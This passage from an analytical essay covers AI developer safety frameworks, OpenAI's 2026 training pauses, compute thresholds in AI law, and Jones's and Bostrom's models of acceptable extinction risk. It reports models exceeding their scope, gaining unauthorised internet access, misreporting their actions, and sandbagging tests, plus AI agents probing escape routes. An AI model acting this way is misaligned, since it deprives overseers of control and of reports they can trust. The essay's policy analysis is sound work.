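The Critical rule was soon tested when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

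The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August after setting new security requirements. It may regard those requirements as meeting the rule, but the framework gives outsiders no standard to compare them with, so a rule that appeared to set a fixed minimum depended on OpenAI's judgement.

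OpenAI then set different limits for different users. Most customers would get Astra with its advanced cyber abilities blocked, while a small group of testers got fuller access, with more people who defend computer systems to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. This is the loss from wrongly blocked actions that the approval threshold includes. A customer who never needed the blocked abilities loses little unless the safeguards often block other work by mistake.

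The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework combines thresholds with judgement. It sets "critical capability levels" for areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviews it before release. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently", the word "acceptable" doesn't specify how much risk the company will tolerate.

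Under all of these frameworks, a higher test score brings stricter conditions, so an AI that wants more freedom has a reason to score low, as in the model of caps and testing. OpenAI addresses this sandbagging by using tests that overcome it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. The second option applies a worst-case rule to capability instead of to outcomes.

### When OpenAI cut or withheld a grant

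Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed four decisions to hold back a model or its training:

| Disclosed | What OpenAI withheld | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Internal access to a model built for very long tasks | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Limited access restored under new monitoring |
| 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
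| 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Acting beyond its authority and misreporting what it had done | Still an example of a held-back model on 18 November |

In the July case, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff discovered the failures by using the model under supervision. This supports Gans's point that some harms show up only in use. But the trial wasn't fully contained, because the model published results on a public site although staff had told it to post them only inside the company. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they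 missed to be minor.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the cost of the computing it covers. Under the approval threshold, perfect monitoring of a $1,000 run would therefore cost $200, which is worth paying if the chance of a $1 million accident is above one in 5,000.

Monitoring also has to lead to action in time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September an alert came 15 minutes after the research model's unauthorised behaviour, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, staff missed that deadline by a wide margin.

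The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found, so the wait had option value. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation, found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes. The pauses were also too short to test Anthropic's argument about competition, because a developer that stops for 11 days loses very little time to its competitors.

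OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer forgoing capability because of misalignment. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks but worse at staying within its authority. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI hasn't quantified either side of it, so we can't tell how risk-averse the decision was.

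Most of these decisions followed bad behaviour rather than a capability score. OpenAI has since moved its procedures in the same direction. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and it now runs frontier training without live internet access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, names four outside organisations that will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. With such assessors, judgements about what counts as "sufficiently" or "acceptable" could depend less on the word of a company that gains from going ahead.

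### Compute as a legal trigger

Governments need a way to decide which AI models to regulate that they can apply to companies they don't run, and several have chosen training compute. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

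California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

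California law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher, so the law could cover a risk that the company's framework does not.

In these laws, a compute threshold triggers scrutiny but doesn't cap what anyone may build. The argument for using compute this way is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, the figure is hard to fake, and the threshold spares small companies. Suppose 20 new models exceed the threshold, four of which would each cause an accident without review, and 200 fall below it, one of which would. If each review costs 1 unit and always works, reviewing the 20 models above the threshold prevents four accidents at a cost of 20 units. Reviewing the 200 below it prevents one more at a cost of 200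 units, which is worthwhile only if an accident costs more than that.

The argument against compute thresholds is that compute is only a proxy for risk, and the relation between the two changes. Anthropic gives the example of algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^25 in just over two years, putting it below even the European threshold. Lowering the threshold every year would fix this but would also make it cover more and more small developers.

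Training compute also leaves out much of what an AI system is granted. OpenAI's long-horizon model caused trouble partly because it kept trying for so long, which depends on how much compute and time it gets when used. The training total doesn't indicate whether a model has access to sensitive systems or respects its limits, either. Because of these gaps, a model below the threshold shouldn't be treated as safe, but the threshold is still useful as an easy first filter, especially when a regulator can add models by name.

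### Whether misalignment rises with capability

Compute and capability thresholds track risk better if more capable systems are also more misaligned. Recent evidence on whether they are is mixed, though in September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope actions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests of the same two models suggest the opposite. One test gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model to date.

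The results may be compatible, because the institute counted actions that the model carried out, while OpenAI counted attempts. Suppose both models tried to exceed their scope in 30% of the institute's runs, and Astra succeeded 97% of the time but GPT-5.6 Sol only 21%. The institute's rates would then be about 29% and 6%, even though the models were equally inclined to exceed their scope. In the earlier toy model, this would be a rise in the harm a misaligned system does, not in q, the chance that it is misaligned. The principal should tighten the grant in either case, but only a rise in q would mean that training had made the system's aims worse.

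The tests also differed in other ways. OpenAI designed the first of its tests after the Hugging Face attack and trained Astra with particular attention to safety restrictions, so Astra may have improved most on the behaviour OpenAI was looking for. A score of zero also can't rule out rare attempts.

The long-horizon model's behavior is consistent with the idea that greater capability exposes an existing problem. Earlier models given the same conflicting instructions gave up when they hit a barrier, but this one kept looking for a way past it. A firm that judged the earlier models by results would have overestimated how well they behaved.

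GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because it also misreported its actions more than its predecessor did. OpenAI had made it more persistent, and this may have left it less likely to stay within limits. If so, misalignment fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, at least on OpenAI's tests, and rose again in the next version.

Three models from one developer can't establish a general trend, particularly when the developer changed its safety training between them. The older experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a larger language model exploited its proxy no more than a smaller one, are also inconclusive. I think there is stronger evidence that capability increases the damage a given flaw can do than that it makes flaws more common. This gives developers a reason to measure attempts as well as successes, and to test each new version even when the last one behaved well.

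## How much extinction risk to accept for growth and longer lives

None of the companies in the last section states how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each tried to calculate the highest acceptable risk of human extinction by weighing it against the growth and longer lives that AI might bring. In their models, that risk ranges from zero to more than 97%, depending on the assumptions.

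### Trading extinction risk for growth

In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises the growth of consumption per person to g a year but brings a risk δ a year that everybody dies. Society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. If people survive, they keep the level of consumption they have reached. If c₀ is consumption today and death counts as zero, society should maximise

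e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years of AI, and the second is the utility of consumption after T years of growth.

One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption and brings a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, v = u(c)/(u′(c) × c). Society should stop when the expected loss equals the gain:

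δ × v = g

Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today by dividing the value of a year of life, roughly $250,000, by consumption per person, about $40,000. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v rises and the gamble gets less attractive.

With logarithmic utility, v rises by g for every year the AI runs. Society therefore stops when v₀ + gT = g/δ, where v₀ is today's value of v, and the best duration is

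T = 1/δ − v₀/g

With growth of g = 10% and a yearly extinction risk of δ = 1%, the formula says society should use the AI for 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises by a factor of 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With δ = 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10 years, so society shouldn't start. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Since nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, the model with logarithmic utility gives very little guidance.

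Logarithmic utility also implies, strangely, that a lower yearly risk can lead to a higher total risk of extinction. If engineers cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the best duration rises to 140 years and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%, because the extra years of growth add more risk than the safety improvement removes.

Stronger risk aversion changes this. Jones uses the function

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

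where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then

v = ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

If we set today's consumption to 1 and v₀ to 6, ū is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. With g/δ = 10, society stops when 7c − 1 = 10 in the first case and when 6.5c² − 0.5 = 10 in the second. Dividing ln c by g gives the number of years:

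| Risk aversion (γ) | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

These results match the ones Jones reports. At δ = 2%, all three durations are zero because v, at 6, already exceeds g/δ, at 5.

The coefficient matters so much because it determines how quickly v rises from 6 to 10 as consumption grows. With γ = 2, v rises roughly in proportion to consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough. With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold. At γ = 2, the total risk that society should accept never exceeds 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk.

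People with less to lose would accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5. At δ = 2%, where the average American wouldn't run the AI at all, this person would run it for about five years, with a 10% chance of extinction. But we can't use these settings to work out what risk the poorest people in the world should accept. Anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average (about $5,700 a year) has negative utility, so in the model, their life is worse than death.

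### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also cure diseases. In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner adds up everyone's utility, including that of people not yet born, and discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. The death rate raises the effective discount rate to 2%. For γ = 2, welfare is proportional to

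7/R − 1/(R + growth rate)

where R is the effective discount rate. Without AI this is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With growth of 10%, it is about 342, so society should adopt AI if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. The same calculation gives these limits:

| What AI brings if people survive | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Growth of 10% | 4.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 7.1% |
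| Life expectancy of 200 years, growth still 2% | 26% |
| Life expectancy of 200 years and growth of 10% | 29% |

(The third row is an added calculation, and the others are Jones's.) Even unlimited consumption adds little, because utility is already close to its maximum. Longer lives don't run into this limit, because in this model another year of life is worth as much to someone who has lived 150 years as to someone who has lived 50. The gain from better medicine and the loss from extinction are also in the same units, years of life.

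A planner who cares more about the future accepts less extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but more if AI also doubles life expectancy. When Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the acceptable risk in the case of unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

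The 91% limit is sensitive to the model's assumptions. The model keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, almost fast enough to cancel the discounting. With a discount rate of zero instead of −0.45%, the limit is 52%. Jones argues that population growth isn't essential to the result, and gives an example with a fixed number of births a year, no discounting and twice the life expectancy. The limit in that example is 50%, which is still very high but much lower than 91%.

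Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction worse, and they should accept less risk than his tables suggest. His model leaves out spending on safety, and he acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until it is as safe as people can make it. Bostrom's model focuses on this delay.

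### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky heart surgery, whereas many writers have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient who refuses the surgery will eventually die of the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

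Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes it keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

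(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 98.6%. But if superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

These limits come from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, so they don't imply that people should accept a 97% risk if they could reduce it by waiting.

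### How long to wait for safer AI

Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. Let m₀ be people's yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ their risk after a successful one. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and the time it takes to get there is

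t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

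If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths. If it is very fast, people don't have to wait long. The longest delays come in between, when the starting risk is high. (A commenter on the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found a misprint in Bostrom's version of this table. With a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

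The delays also depend on how people value future years. Bostrom first adds a discount rate of 3% a year, then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, and then adds mild risk aversion about the amount of good life people get.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
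| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, with life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| The same, with mild risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life also gets better after launch, some of the benefit comes sooner, which favours an earlier launch.

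The effect of risk aversion looks small because Bostrom's coefficient is only 0.26, which he describes as typical of estimates in health economics. Someone with this coefficient would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But if we treat 40 and 1,400 years as certain lifespans and ignore discounting, the same person should accept up to a 93% risk of death for the longer one. With a coefficient of 0.9, the limit is 30%. People's choices can hardly have shown how they value a thousand extra years, so a coefficient estimated from ordinary lifespans is weak evidence here.

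Bostrom's model also overstates the death rate, because it turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The current rate is less than 0.8% a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day among roughly eight billion people. Most people alive today are young enough that they will probably die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With a death rate of 0.8% to 1%, which allows for the ageing of people now alive, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from 8 months to roughly nine to eleven years. The correction matters less if life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, since a death rate of 1% then raises the best delay from nothing to about a year and a half. The argument for hurrying therefore seems to depend more on how much better life would become than on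 how many people die each day.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the system they intend to deploy. Bostrom therefore separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between its creation and full deployment. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that.

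Suppose AGI is available now. With the discounting, better lives and mild risk aversion described above, the best pause lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so the conclusion that a pause should be brief depends largely on the assumption that rapid progress will be brief. Bostrom gives reasons for this assumption, such as the easiest problems getting solved first, but no measurements.

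In Bostrom's model, if AGI is ten years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, it is best to reach AGI as fast as possible. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The case for speeding up development and pausing later depends on confidence that developers and their competitors will be able to pause. With a starting risk of 50%, building AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years reduces the risk to about 26%. Taking the full ten years and launching without a pause reduces it to 30%, while building AGI immediately and launching without a pause leaves it at 50%.

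Bostrom also models a decision-maker who doesn't know the risk at first and learns about it from tests, each of which fails with a probability equal to the current risk. In the schedule above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second schedule, with faster progress in the later years, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing makes people better off under both schedules because they can launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. However, the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

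These calculations assume that somebody can simply choose a date. Bostrom warns that a real pause might come too early, move the work to less careful developers or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, which is close to what Anthropic now promises to do. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months, which is shorter than most of the optimal pauses in his model when risk is high. For these reasons, he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

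### The assumption behind each result

Most of the difference between Jones's strict limits and Bostrom's generous ones comes from their assumptions about how much longer people would live, rather than from risk aversion. If we put Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years into Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk rises from 29% to 72%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, Bostrom's limit is 33%, close to Jones's.

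Risk aversion about consumption therefore gives little reason to avoid the gamble if AI could make lives very long. Only strong risk aversion about length of life would. Bostrom considers one such view, in which a life is full at about seventy and further years add little. The best delay would then be considerably longer, because the young would be risking the years that matter most to gain years of little value. He rejects the view because old age would no longer bring illness and decline. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

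If people could live longer without superintelligence, they would have less reason to hurry. Suppose AGI is available now, the risk is 50%, and ordinary medicine has already cut the death rate to 1/1,400. In Bostrom's phased model, the best pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and is 14.9 years at 1.5%. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that he treats this as a side case instead of estimating how likely such medicine is. Several also mention cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

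Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity research would be a reason to delay AI development, but replies that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow so far. He adds that a delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks the person-affecting view would favour much slower AI development if people and civilisation were otherwise safe.

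The models also treat extinction as the worst outcome. One commenter fears that the people who control a superintelligence might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If the harm of the bad outcome equaled the benefit of 1,400 years of good life, the 97% limit would fall to 49%, even without discounting or risk aversion.

### Whose lives count

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. One commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

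If we care only about whether humanity survives, the timing formula recommends a much longer delay, because humanity can survive a wait during which many individuals die. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from causes other than AI, and a successful superintelligence removes this danger, so m₀ is 0.1% and m₁ is zero. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model, and the risk at launch is below 1% instead of about 19%. With a 1% yearly risk from other causes, the best delay is still about eight years.

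Caring about the future can favour speed over delay. Bostrom cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend much on safety. Faster growth could then improve long-run survival by shortening this dangerous period, even if it raises the risk for a while.

Quite a small concern for future generations is enough to overturn the case for launching almost immediately. The commenter who found the misprint calculated the delays that would result if existing people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years, life expectancy falls from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. With the same sacrifice, every case in Bostrom's first table of delays has a delay of at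 least four years.

Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct on its own. He studies its implications because it may be one part of a more complex view, and he leaves an analysis that takes future generations into account to later work. He also thinks it matches government behavior better than a view that gives all possible future people equal weight, since governments spend far more on current citizens. His critic answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

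Another commenter defends Bostrom on this point by citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Birth rates seem like poor evidence to me, because someone can want no children and still want humanity to continue.

The objectors have a stronger case about how Bostrom presents his results. He says clearly that his analysis is restricted to existing people, but doesn't repeat this when he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy". In the online copy, he calls it "plausible" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the version on his own website he calls this "clear". "Plausible" is the better word, given the problem with the death rate and how sensitive the results are to discounting.

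### Who may accept the gamble

Haggstrom also doubts that the model captures what existing people want. He accepts that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend lives greatly, but guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, another critic, notes that people want things a sum of healthy years leaves out, such as a happy life for their children or a world that doesn't end.

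Bostrom thinks that people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out, because a grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandparent's. This addresses the objection only for relatives who are already alive.

A surgical patient can also refuse the operation, but nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Haggstrom therefore wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which he recognises would amount to a complete ban.

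Even with majority consent, some people would face a much larger risk than they would choose. If safety improves by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with a constant 10% chance of dying each year should launch once the risk of extinction is below 48%, while someone with a 1% chance should wait until it is about 8%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, favours an earlier launch. But the young and healthy would lose the most years if the launch failed.

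His paper doesn't discuss consent. In the online discussion, he says that analyzing the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as it can help a patient. He expects the outcome to depend on processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.
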